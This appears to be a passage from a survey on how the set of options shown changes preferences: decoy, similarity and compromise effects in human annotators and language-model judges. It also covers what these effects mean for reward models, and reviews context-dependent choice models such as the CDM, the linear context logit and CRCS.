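Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that no embedding avoids every difficulty. If an embedding represents two answers identically, they must get the same score, even if people clearly prefer one. A finer embedding can separate them, but it may expose disagreements that no set of scores can fit. For example, annotators as a group might prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, each by two to one. Each preference alone gives a score gap of 0.69, so the three gaps add up to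 2.08 around the loop, but with fixed scores they must add up to zero. In tests on three real preference datasets, an embedding of intermediate detail often fitted the choices best.

Researchers have also proposed changing how a reward model combines people's choices:

- Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), as Dong and colleagues describe their work, reweight the standard training objective so that the scores respect majority preferences between pairs. In the short-and-long example, this would keep the short answer first. They also analyse near copies.
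- *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a voting rule that gives each option a probability of selection and considers what happens when options have clones. Such a rule can help to pick a winner but doesn't measure preference strength.
- Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, which is wide when annotators disagree for hidden reasons.
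- Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, divides people into types with separate logit models, and uses what is known about each person to decide how much each type counts. Nowak has so far trained it only on synthetic data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on data from Anthropic, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on both sets of choices scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. That share fell to 13 per cent when a version of their method ranked answers by a pessimistic estimate of their score, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Developers can use the method to find where a single score hides disagreement, but they still have to decide how to weigh one group's wishes against another's.

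Dividing people into types deals most directly with the cause of the failure that Xu and colleagues found. A logit model for the majority would predict an even split between the two near copies and almost no choices of the third answer, while a model for the minority would predict that nearly everyone chooses the third. Mixed in the right proportions, the two models give 60 and 40 per cent when one copy is paired with the third answer, and 30, 30 and 40 per cent when all three are shown. But this works only if developers can identify the types, and it won't correct a context effect that occurs within each person.

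### A learner that is wrong about the options

All these methods assume developers know which options each person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when they don't. In their example, a robot watches someone buy peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper one with more peanuts, but the shopper notices only the expensive one. The robot assumes she considered both and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

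This error can make the robot infer the reverse of a strong preference. Suppose the shopper notices the cheaper pack on one trip in five, and always buys it when she does. She buys the flashy pack on the other 80 per cent of trips, so the robot estimates a utility gap of 1.39 in that pack's favour, even though she chose the cheaper one whenever she noticed both.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrated the best route she could through a grid containing patches of lava, choosing from a limited set of routes. A learner was given the value she placed on reaching the goal and used the logit formula to infer how much she cared about avoiding lava and finishing quickly. The researchers gave the learner the wrong set of options and measured its regret, which is how much worse it did by her true values than it would have with the correct set. They ran 24 cases of each kind of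 mistake.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Mistake in the learner's list of her options | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omits some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes some false options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes some false options | 0.23 |
| No | Both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake because the learner usually still chose an equally good route. Negative regret means the mistake helped. The first two averages cancel exactly because swapping the person's real options with the learner's list turns one mistake into the other and reverses its effect. Freedman and colleagues prove that this cancellation holds in general if the person would choose the same route from either list and both arrangements are equally likely.

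The last row is the most dangerous, with regret as high as 24.7 in one case. The person may have had only long routes through a lot of lava and picked the least bad. If every other route on the learner's list is better, she appears to have picked the worst one available. The learner then infers that she wants long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options is safer than assuming too few, because it makes the worst case less likely. But the fourth row shows that extra options can also do harm.

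These settings were artificial, and in most of them the researchers drew the lists at random. In one test with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the learner assumed she had considered others too. Every route to the goal in that grid crossed lava, so the learner drew badly wrong conclusions, with a regret of 0.67.

If people do satisfy IIA, some estimated utility gaps are still correct when the learner's list of available options is wrong. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly, and the learner gives each option its own score. If the list includes an option she never had, that option's score will be far too low, but the gap between any two real options will still match the ratio of how often she chose them. This no longer holds when scores depend on features, such as packaging or the amount of lava, because an error about one option then changes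 the scores of all the others.

If people's choices depend on context, an analyst who wants to correct for a decoy has to know whether the person saw it. A log of four suggested replies doesn't show whether the support worker read all four or stopped after the second, or whether she seriously considered writing her own.

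## Choice-set effects among human annotators and language models

Annotators usually compare two answers at a time, so ordinary preference data can't show whether a third answer would change the choice between them. No published study seems to have tested the decoy or compromise effect in people's judgements of AI answers. Researchers have looked for a similarity effect, but their results were weak. They know more about these effects in language models, which increasingly judge answers in place of annotators, simulate people in studies, or shop and book for them.

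### Near copies in people's votes

The closest thing to a direct test on people is *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026). It uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people wrote prompts and rated two to four answers on one screen. The answers came from 21 language models. The paper treats the highest-rated answer as the person's choice and tests whether one model's answer was chosen less often, relative to an unrelated model's answer, when the set also contained an answer from a model closely related to the first.

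For Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and 2.1, the near copy moved the utility gap by 0.40 in favour of the unrelated answer (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 0.69), enough to turn an even split into 60 to 40. The shift averaged 0.17 across the two pairs of versions in the data and was close to zero for models that shared only a generation or a developer. None of these averages was clearly different from zero. The Claude result could arise without any one person's preferences changing, because it pools people with different tastes and prompts.

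Bakshi and colleagues also analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt. These votes can't test IIA, since every choice set is a pair, but they can test whether utility gaps add up as the logit model requires. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of the 7,797 untied votes between them, a utility gap of 0.61. The two models' results against other models imply a win rate of only 60.3 per cent, a gap of 0.42.

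Across the site, gaps between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the models' overall scores implied, compared with 1.26 times for different sizes of one model and 1.12 times for other models from the same developer. People may compare near copies on the few details that differ, which would make their votes less noisy. They also declared more ties between versions, and the ratio for versions fell to 1.21 when the analysis included ties. So a single scale doesn't quite fit even pairwise votes.

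It is unclear whether reward models have the same problem, because they score an answer to a particular prompt rather than a model's answers in general. In an older dataset of human judgements about summaries, gaps between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as large as expected. When the researchers analysed the dataset's two halves separately, the ratios were 1.02 and 1.08, neither clearly different from 1.

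### What an annotation records

Some researchers doubt that annotations record preferences at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine annotators' choices. An annotator may have a stable preference, or may construct one from whatever the display makes prominent. She may have no opinion and pick an answer because the task requires one. She may also have a firm preference about something else, for example if she takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the developer meant informative.

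The logit formula can't distinguish an annotator who picks at random from one who has thought carefully and finds two answers equally good, because both produce a utility gap of about zero. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can be informative, and that someone who picks an answer in 75 per cent of contexts can reasonably count as weakly preferring it. But they object to treating every inconsistency this way, including those caused by wording or order. They expect stable preferences in many simple judgements of quality, and are more worried about questions of harm, politics and values.

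They tested the argument on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The removed annotators must therefore have rated differently, on average, from the rest. But random answers and sincere minority views could both produce that difference, so the difference doesn't show how many annotators had no preference.

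Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking whether annotators give the same response when a question is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its answers in a different order. They would also check whether different groups understand the criteria the same way. None of these checks changes which other answers are shown, so an annotator could pass them all and still be susceptible to decoys.

### Choice blindness

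People sometimes don't notice when an experimenter presents the option they rejected as the one they chose, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested it with 50 people recruited online, who read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. In four of each person's comparisons, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice.

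Participants detected only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then defended the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate". Some people wrote justifications that matched their original choice without reporting a swap, so the detection rate may underestimate how much they remembered.

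This result shows that what people say about a choice depends on how the experimenter asks about it. It isn't evidence of a context effect, because the same two answers were available throughout and the swap came after the choice. It also doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The justification page did not show the two answers side by side, and someone can have a good reason for picking one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and soon forget which one they picked.

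Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, with 200 pairs of answers in each condition. After a model chose an answer and explained why, the next message calmly attributed the opposite choice to it. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. Some of the models that resisted seem to have relied on the explanation still in the conversation. When the first reply contained only a letter, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Models were also more likely to accept the false claim when their original preference was weak.

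In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on data with some choices deliberately reversed. Reversing 10 per cent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing about 16 per cent halved the average score difference in a small reward model, and reversing about 33 per cent halved it in a larger one. Random reversals can shrink a utility gap without changing which answer is preferred. For example, if 90 per cent of people prefer an answer and a tenth of the choices are reversed at random, the answer still wins with a recorded share of 82 per cent, but its utility gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. A developer who checks only whether a reward model picks the right answer could therefore miss a large error in estimated preference strength.

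### Model judges and near copies

Choice-set effects are easier to test in language models than in people because researchers can control exactly what a model judge sees. Bakshi and colleagues collected answers to 200 Arena prompts from eight language models. They had four other models, each from a different developer, pick the best answer from sets of two or three. In some sets of three, the third answer came from a model closely related to one that wrote another answer in the set, and in others it came from an unrelated model of similar strength.

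Having a near copy in the set moved the gap by an average of 0.10 in favour of the dissimilar answer (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.16). This average pools choices across prompts. Because related models tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, pooling can produce a similarity effect even if the judge satisfies IIA on each prompt. Comparing choices within each prompt reduced the average shift to 0.03, which was no longer clearly different from zero. Two of the four judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed shifts of 0.12 each.

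Order can matter far more than this. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 pairwise judgements from four families of openly available models. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4 per cent of pairs. A judge that ignored both content and order would reverse its verdict half the time, so a higher rate suggests a preference for a position. Adding a third answer can also change the positions of the other two, so a test of choice-set effects has to balance the order, as Bakshi and colleagues did.

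### Adding one option to a list

The most precise measurements come from a task with correct answers. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. For example, given a customer's message to a bank, it estimates which of several requests the customer is making. The researchers published their plan in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. On items where both the correct option and the strongest wrong one were plausible, they measured the gap between the two and then added a third option.

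The table gives results for two collections of customer requests. The typical shift is a root mean square, which counts shifts in both directions and excludes the model's random variation. The average shift is for lists with the new option last.

| Added option | Typical shift in the gap | Average shift towards the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | 0.05 |
| Random option from the same collection | 0.20–0.21 | 0.03 |
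| Similar to the correct option | 0.26–0.31 | 0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong option | 0.24–0.32 | 0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong option | 0.43–0.52 | 0.36 |

Even an unrelated topic changed the gap, though it received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability. The effect grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, the typical shift was 1.02 when all the added options were unrelated, and 0.80 when the researchers added the rest of the same collection first and then unrelated ones.

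An option similar to the wrong one took probability from it. This is a similarity effect, the opposite of a decoy effect. But a similar label isn't necessarily worse than the one it resembles, and Rajput and colleagues leave tests with dominated options to future work.

Two other models help explain the shifts. One scored each option separately and then converted the scores to probabilities, and its utility gaps changed by only 0.01 to 0.03. The other read the whole list in its prompt, and its gaps changed by 0.70 to 1.10. Like the first model, a standard reward model scores each answer separately, so it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) by design. A language model that reads several answers together before picking one may not satisfy it.

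### Decoys in hiring, traffic and shopping

Experiments with dominated options have found decoy effects in language models. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapted Huber and colleagues' design into text prompts to test models trained to follow instructions. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured a job candidate more when the set included a candidate who was clearly worse. A wider range of candidates could act as decoys for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 showed stronger signs of a compromise effect. However, an initial test with GPT-4 found no effect when the job was mechanical engineer.

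Removing an option can also change a model's ranking of the others. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) compared rankings of four answers with rankings of three. The order of the remaining answers changed considerably when the correct answer was removed, and less when a wrong one was. This is more serious for an analyst than a shift in the utility gap, because even the ranking depends on the choice set.

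In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, Sun and Li (2025) found a similar shift when a language model stood in for groups of travellers choosing between a toll road and a free one. Adding an inferior toll road to the simulation shifted travellers towards the original toll road, which Sun and Li describe as a decoy-like effect. They point out that conventional traffic models, which often reduce each road to a single cost, don't capture such comparisons unless the modeller builds them in.

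Each simulated day, the language model processed the travel experience and listed the roads that travellers would want to use more. A separate formula then adjusted the traffic shares, so the shares do not directly measure the model's choice probabilities, and the size of the shift may depend partly on the formula. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the decoy effect, so the result is weak evidence that real drivers would respond to an inferior toll road in the same way.

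Decoys may also affect AI agents that shop on websites. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study by co-author Kevin Bösch as showing that the decoy effect carries over to agents that operate graphical interfaces, though their own experiment did not test this.

### Effects of order, wording and nudges

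Halimeh and colleagues ran 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in a simulated grocery shop where each agent chose one product from each of six categories. Some agents saw a preselected product and others saw cues about what other shoppers did. Both nudges changed what the agents bought. Longer reasoning made the agents less susceptible to the preselected product but more susceptible to the social cues.

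Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared agents with people. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, mostly choices between two products on a shopping site, and gave 30 people the same pairs. Among the people, being first changed a product's chance of selection by 4 percentage points, a higher rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4 and a nudge such as a "best seller" label by 9.9. Some of the effects on agents exceeded 90 points. A 10-point shift from 45 to 55 per cent moves the utility gap by 0.40, while a 90-point shift from 5 to 95 per cent moves it by 5.89. However, the agents in the main experiments had no information about what the user wanted, so a small cue could easily determine their choice.

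Models can also respond to a cue in the same direction as people without making the same trade-offs. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) used a benchmark of 140,000 trials to give 12 models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. Like people, every model chose the better product more often when the prompt suggested a treat, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it.

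In people, such cues reduce sensitivity to price and increase sensitivity to quality. The researchers tested ten of the models for both changes and found them together in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue. A simulated shopper might therefore choose the premium product about as often as a real shopper does, while its choices give a misleading estimate of how much real shoppers value extra quality.

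In all three experiments, the researchers changed the order, the wording or the prominence of an option while mostly offering the same number of products. The results show that presentation affects models' choices, but the experiments don't test IIA. Cherep and colleagues included a small experiment with three products, but their main evidence comes from pairs.

### Reading preference strength from a model

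Analysts can fit the logit model to a language model's choices as they do to a person's. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms and calculated how much each model would pay for features such as a harbour view. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave interpretable values, generally higher than those from a study of people. Describing the user as a business traveller or listing expensive past choices raised the values, while describing them as a student or listing cheap past choices lowered them. Several smaller models gave unusable results because they tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, or appeared to prefer higher prices.

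A language model also has a setting called temperature, which controls how random its output is. If a model picks one of two letters 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, it picks that letter about 84 per cent of the time at 0.5 and always at 0. The estimated gap goes from 0.85 to 1.69 to infinity, although the options and the model's training haven't changed. Temperature therefore acts like the logit model's scale parameter, except that the analyst chooses it. Bakshi and colleagues sampled their judges at a temperature of 1, while Reusens and colleagues used 0, so raw gaps from the two studies can't be compared with each other or with a person's.

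Expressing preferences as amounts of money avoids part of this problem, because each amount is a ratio of two estimated effects and the scale cancels out. The amounts still depend on the prompt, and they don't measure a particular user's preferences unless the model represents her well. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes a benchmark built from 31,865 real shopping sessions. Language models working from a prompt alone did poorly on it at predicting what shoppers did next.

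If a developer replaces annotators with model judges, the judges' context effects can enter the reward model even if people don't share them, and people's own context effects can disappear from the data. Having the judge rate each option separately would make its gaps more stable but might make its choices less accurate. When Rajput and colleagues replaced Jev's choice from a list with a yes-or-no question about each option, added options moved the gaps by less than 0.02, but the model picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Seeing the alternatives evidently helped it choose, even though it made the probabilities harder to compare across lists.

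Models have one advantage over people for measuring choice-set effects. An analyst can start a new conversation with a model for every trial, whereas a person who sees the same pair of answers many times may remember her earlier choice. The main experiments on Jev cost less than seven dollars, so a developer who relies on a model judge can afford to measure how much its estimated utility gaps change across the choice sets it will be given. The result applies only to that model and prompt, not to the people the model replaces.

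## Models that put the choice set into the utility function

An analyst who expects other options to change the utility gap between two options can use a context-dependent model, in which an option's utility includes terms for the other options in the choice set. Most of these models also give each option an intrinsic value, the part of its utility that stays the same whatever other options are shown. Researchers have attached the context terms to particular options, to attributes such as price, and to the errors people make when they compare options.

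### A push from each option on every other

The most general model gives every option a separate utility, u(x|C), in every choice set C and puts these utilities into the logit formula. It can fit any pattern of choices, but it predicts nothing about a set that nobody has chosen from. Seshadri and colleagues rewrite its utilities as

u(x|C) = v(x) + Σ v(x|y) + Σ v(x|y,z) + …

The first sum runs over the other options in C, and the second runs over pairs of them. The term v(x) is the intrinsic value of x, and v(x|y) is the change in its utility when y is present. The term v(x|y,z) is any further change that occurs only when y and z are both present, and larger groups have their own terms.

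Keeping only v(x) gives the logit model. Keeping the pairwise terms as well gives the context-dependent random utility model (CDM). With n options in total, the logit model has n − 1 free parameters, the CDM has n(n − 1) − 1, and the general model has (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. The counts are 9, 89 and 4,097 for ten options, and 19, 379 and more than nine million for twenty.

Seshadri and colleagues then merge the two kinds of term into a single number, p(x,z) = v(x|z) − v(z), which is the push of z on x. This subtracts the other options' intrinsic values from x's utility instead of adding x's own. The change lowers every utility in the set by the same amount, so it leaves the choice probabilities alone. The formula becomes

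P(x|C) = exp(U(x)) / Σ exp(U(y)), where U(x) = Σ p(x,z).

The sum in U(x) runs over every option in C except x. An analyst fits the pushes by finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the pushes with a hypothetical drinks market from a 1985 paper by Batsell and Polking. Shoppers want a cola half the time and a lemon-lime drink the other half. They choose Pepsi over Coke 98 per cent of the time and 7-Up over Sprite 90 per cent. Four non-zero pushes reproduce the shares in all 11 possible choice sets: −3.91 from Pepsi on Coke, −0.02 from Coke on Pepsi, −2.30 from 7-Up on Sprite and −0.11 from Sprite on 7-Up. When only Coke and 7-Up are offered, each has a utility of zero and they split the market evenly. When Pepsi is added, Coke's utility falls to −3.91 and Pepsi's is −0.02, so the shares are 1 per cent for Coke,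 49 for Pepsi and 50 for 7-Up. The gap between Coke and 7-Up goes from 0 to −3.91, an extreme similarity effect.

In a CDM, adding z changes the gap between x and y by p(x,z) − p(y,z), whatever else is in the set. This is a strong assumption. In the Paris and London example, adding a London trip without coffee lowered the gap in favour of Paris from 0.85 to 0.41. Under the CDM, adding another decoy with the same pushes would lower the gap by the same amount again, to −0.04. The CDM would be wrong if people ignored the second decoy because it gave them no new information.

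Despite its name, the CDM is not a random utility model in the usual sense, because the distribution of an option's utility depends on the choice set. It can therefore break regularity. Seshadri and colleagues give an example of pushes for which a person picks a over b only 11 per cent of the time, but picks a 80 per cent of the time once c is available. The model can also fit preferences that run in a loop, because it has a separate gap for each pair and these gaps need not add up. With only three options in total, the CDM has five free parameters, as many as the general model, so it can fit almost any result. A good fit to a single decoy experiment is therefore no evidence for it.

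The pushes are specific to particular options, so they don't apply to a new one, and their number grows quickly as options are added. A low-rank version gives each option two short lists of numbers, one for how it responds to others and one for how it affects them. It calculates each push by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Seshadri and colleagues used this version on 3,355 choices in which people picked the odd one out from three nature photographs. With 120 photographs, the full model needs 14,279 parameters, while the low-rank version with two numbers per list needs 480. It predicted held-out choices much better than the logit model. In the fitted low-rank model, a photograph usually pushes down others like it, as expected when the task is to pick the one that differs.

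### A test of IIA

The logit model is the special case of the CDM in which each option pushes all the others equally. An analyst can therefore fit both models to the same data and ask whether the extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would. The test uses

D = 2 (ln L(CDM) − ln L(logit)),

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to all the recorded choices together. If IIA holds and the dataset is large, D follows a chi-square distribution with n(n − 2) degrees of freedom. With six options, that is 24 degrees of freedom, and D would exceed 36.4 only 5 per cent of the time. A larger value leads the analyst to reject IIA.

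Seshadri and colleagues checked the test's error rates by simulating choices among six options, with 1,000 growing datasets for each way of generating the choices. When IIA was true, the test wrongly rejected it just under 5 per cent of the time. When IIA was false, the test rejected it almost every time, even with fairly little data. A similar test that compared the logit model with the general model rejected IIA far too often in small and medium datasets when IIA was true, because the chi-square approximation needs a lot of data when a model has so many parameters.

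The test rejected IIA on records of 5,029 commuting trips and 3,157 shopping trips around San Francisco, with a p-value of about one in ten million. Pooling people with different tastes can also break IIA, so this doesn't show that the options on offer influenced any individual traveller. The CDM did predict held-out trips better than mixtures of logit models, which attribute violations to groups with different fixed tastes. But the available options also depend on the traveller. Someone without a car can't choose to drive, and may feel differently about buses than car owners do.

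Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, tried to separate these causes in a task where people chose the option most similar to a target. They found significant IIA violations both in choice sets designed to produce them and in randomly generated ones, to a comparable degree. A further test suggested that participants judged similarity alike, which points to context effects rather than mixed tastes. Because the task was about similarity, the result doesn't measure how often IIA fails for preferences.

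### Attribute weights that follow the average

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, let the options on display change how much each attribute counts. Their linear context logit gives option i, with attributes x(i), the probability

P(i|C) = exp(w(C) · x(i)) / Σ exp(w(C) · x(j)), where w(C) = θ + A m(C).

The dot multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds the results. The basic weights are θ, and m(C) is the average of each attribute over the choice set. Each entry in the matrix A is how much the average of one attribute raises or lowers the weight on that attribute or another.

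In an example, Tomlinson and Benson score restaurants on price, speed of service and wine, with zero as the average. A diner's basic weights are −1 for price, 1 for speed and 1 for wine. Each extra point in the average price of the restaurants shown lowers the weight on speed by 1 and raises the weight on wine by 1. Burger Express scores −1, 2 and −1, and Steak Deluxe scores 1, 0 and 1. Their average price is zero, so the basic weights apply, and the burger has a utility of 2 and the steak 0. The diner chooses the burger 88 per cent of the time.

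If Château Caviar is added, with scores of 1 for price, −3 for speed and 2 for wine, the average price score rises to 0.33. Speed now has a weight of 0.67 and wine 1.33. The burger's utility is 1 and the steak's is 0.33, so the gap between them falls from 2 to 0.67. The steak's share rises from 12 to 29 per cent even though the new restaurant takes 15 per cent, so this model can also violate regularity.

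The model has d² + d parameters to estimate from the choices, where d is the number of attributes. For a dataset with 100 kinds of sushi and six attributes, that is 42 parameters, compared with 9,899 for the full CDM. The model can also make predictions about a sushi that nobody has been offered. Its fitting problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps improving the fit will reach the best possible fit without getting stuck at a worse one.

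### Neural networks for noisy comparisons

De Peuter and colleagues start from the theory of Howes and colleagues, in which people combine noisy estimates of each option's utility with noisy comparisons of its attributes. If s stands for everything a person observes in this way, the model says that

P(x|C) = the probability that E[u(x) | s, w, θ] is the highest in C.

E[u(x) | s, w, θ] is the utility she should expect from x given her observations. Here w holds the weights she puts on the attributes, and θ now holds the noise levels and how close two attribute values must be for her to treat them as equal.

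Suppose she knows that utilities are normally distributed around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and her estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. She estimates A at 56 and both B and the decoy D at 54. Since half the variation in her estimates is error, she should expect 53 from A and 52 from B and D. She then sees that B is better than D on every attribute. If she takes only this comparison into account, she now expects 56 from B and 48 from D, so she picks B, although A had the highest estimate.

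The analyst sees only the options and the choice. To calculate P(x|C), the analyst would have to average over everything the person might have observed, and for each possibility average again over all the options that could have produced it. No simple formula does this, so De Peuter and colleagues train two neural networks on simulated choosers. The first learns to predict expected utilities from the observations. The second, called the computationally rational choice surrogate (CRCS), learns how often a chooser with given weights and noise levels picks each option, based on simulated choices made with the first network. The analyst then looks for the weights and noise levels that make a real person's choices most probable.

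The networks only approximate the calculations they replace. In a test on gambles, the first network ranked three options in the same order as the original calculation 92 per cent of the time. The second reproduced the range of decoy effects in the original model, but responded less to changes in the noise. A combined version, LC-CRCS, replaces the weights w with w + A m(C), so the average attributes of the options shown can also change how much each attribute counts.

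### Which effects each design can express

| Design | Decoy | Compromise | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDM | Yes | Yes, if each extreme acts separately | Yes |
| Linear context logit | Yes | Only in part | Yes, but not together with compromise |
| CRCS | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The CDM can express any effect that comes from adding one option, because it can fit a separate effect of that option on the utility of each of the others. But Zhang and colleagues treat the compromise effect as a gain that the middle option makes only when both extremes are present, which requires one of the three-way terms that the CDM drops.

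In the linear context logit, the direction of a context effect depends on whether a higher average for an attribute raises or lowers that attribute's weight. Tomlinson and Benson note that an increase in weight fits the decoy effect and a decrease fits the similarity effect. For example, the $1.80 beer has a quality rating of 50 and the $2.60 beer has a rating of 70. Adding a $1.80 beer rated 40 lowers the average quality from 60 to 53. If people then care less about quality, the $1.80 beer rated 50 gains on the $2.60 one, as the decoy effect predicts.

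The same model can't produce both similarity and compromise effects for these two beers. The shift in their gap depends only on where the third beer lies relative to their midpoint, which is $2.20 and 60 points. A copy of the $2.60 beer lies 40 cents and 10 points above the midpoint, while the extreme beer, at $3.40 and 90 points, lies $1.20 and 30 points above it. The extreme beer must therefore move the gap in the same direction as the copy, and three times as far. But the similarity effect requires the copy to hurt the $2.60 beer relative to the cheaper one, and the compromise effect requires the extreme beer to help it. The model also values the $2.60 beer exactly halfway between the $1.80 and $3.40 beers, so the middle beer can never be the most popular of the three. Tomlinson and Benson leave to future work such effects, which depend on how several options relate to one another.

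The theory behind CRCS produces all three effects without a separate term for each. Its few noise parameters make it less able to learn unexpected patterns, such as people caring more about wine when prices are high. De Peuter and colleagues added the linear shift for this reason. Each trained network also works for only one size of choice set, so an analyst who wants to know how a third option changes the gap in a pair would need one network for pairs and another for sets of three.

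### Predicting choices

De Peuter and colleagues compared these models with the plain logit model and with the model from *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020), which assumes that people compare two options only on the few attributes where the options differ most. Bower and Balzano illustrate it with a study in which people judged which of two voting districts was more compact. District A beat B every time, B beat C 67 per cent of the time, and A beat C only 70 per cent of the time. If utility gaps added up, the last two results would imply that A beats B just 53 per cent of the time. A and B may differ on one striking feature that decides the judgement, while B and C look so alike that people have to weigh all their features.

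The table shows how well each model predicted choices that the researchers held back from fitting. Each figure is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked, summed over all the held-out choices, so lower is better.

| Data | Logit | Salient features | Linear context logit | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, sets of three | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
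| Voting districts, pairs | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars, sets of six | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Houses, sets of three | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

LC-CRCS predicted significantly better than the logit, salient-feature and linear models on hotels, districts and houses, but the gains were modest. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the chosen hotel rose from 39 per cent with the logit model to 41 per cent with LC-CRCS, and for districts it rose from 53 to 54 per cent. People saw the districts in pairs, so a third option can't explain that gain. The hotel sets were designed to produce context effects, so ordinary sets might show a smaller improvement.

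The linear context logit did best on the car data, though its lead over CRCS was not significant. De Peuter and colleagues suggest that they had too few sets of cars to train their networks properly. Tomlinson and Benson fitted their model to the same survey and found that people shown more trucks put more weight on a vehicle being a truck. They traced this to the survey's design, which offered households vehicles similar to the one they planned to buy next. People who wanted trucks saw more trucks, so some of the linear model's success may come from learning how the researchers picked the options.

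When the choice set reflects what a person already wants, no context-dependent model can establish whether the options changed that person's preferences. Tomlinson and Benson found that people who saw more hotels on promotion on the travel site Expedia were more willing to pay a high price, but they couldn't tell whether the promotions had caused this. The sushi survey avoids this problem because its researchers drew each person's ten options at random. People offered oilier sushi showed a stronger aversion to oiliness, and the linear context logit fitted the whole dataset significantly better than the logit model. On held-out choices, however, it ranked the sushi people picked no better than the logit model did.

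The choice of model matters more when data are scarce. De Peuter and colleagues simulated interviews with 75 of the people who had judged houses for Dumbalska and colleagues. At each of 25 steps, an algorithm picked the recorded question expected to be most informative. From the first answer on, CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted the person's remaining choices significantly better than the other models. The linear context logit had nearly matched CRCS on the full data, but it needs many answers to learn effects that CRCS predicts from the start.

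The options in these tests all had listed attributes. De Peuter and colleagues say that CRCS could be applied to a language model's answers if someone described each answer by a set of features, but this would leave out how annotators read and interpret the text.

### Partial orders and neural set models

*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) derives context effects from incomplete rankings. Suppose a person ranks B above D but has no fixed view of A. The model randomly draws a complete ranking of the options shown that is consistent with her existing preferences. If only A and B are shown, each comes first half the time. Adding D raises B's chance of ranking above A to two in three, because two of the three rankings that place B above D also place it above A. The theory of Howes and colleagues uses the same count. The model therefore produces a decoy effect while keeping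 each ranking free of loops, which the CDM does not guarantee.

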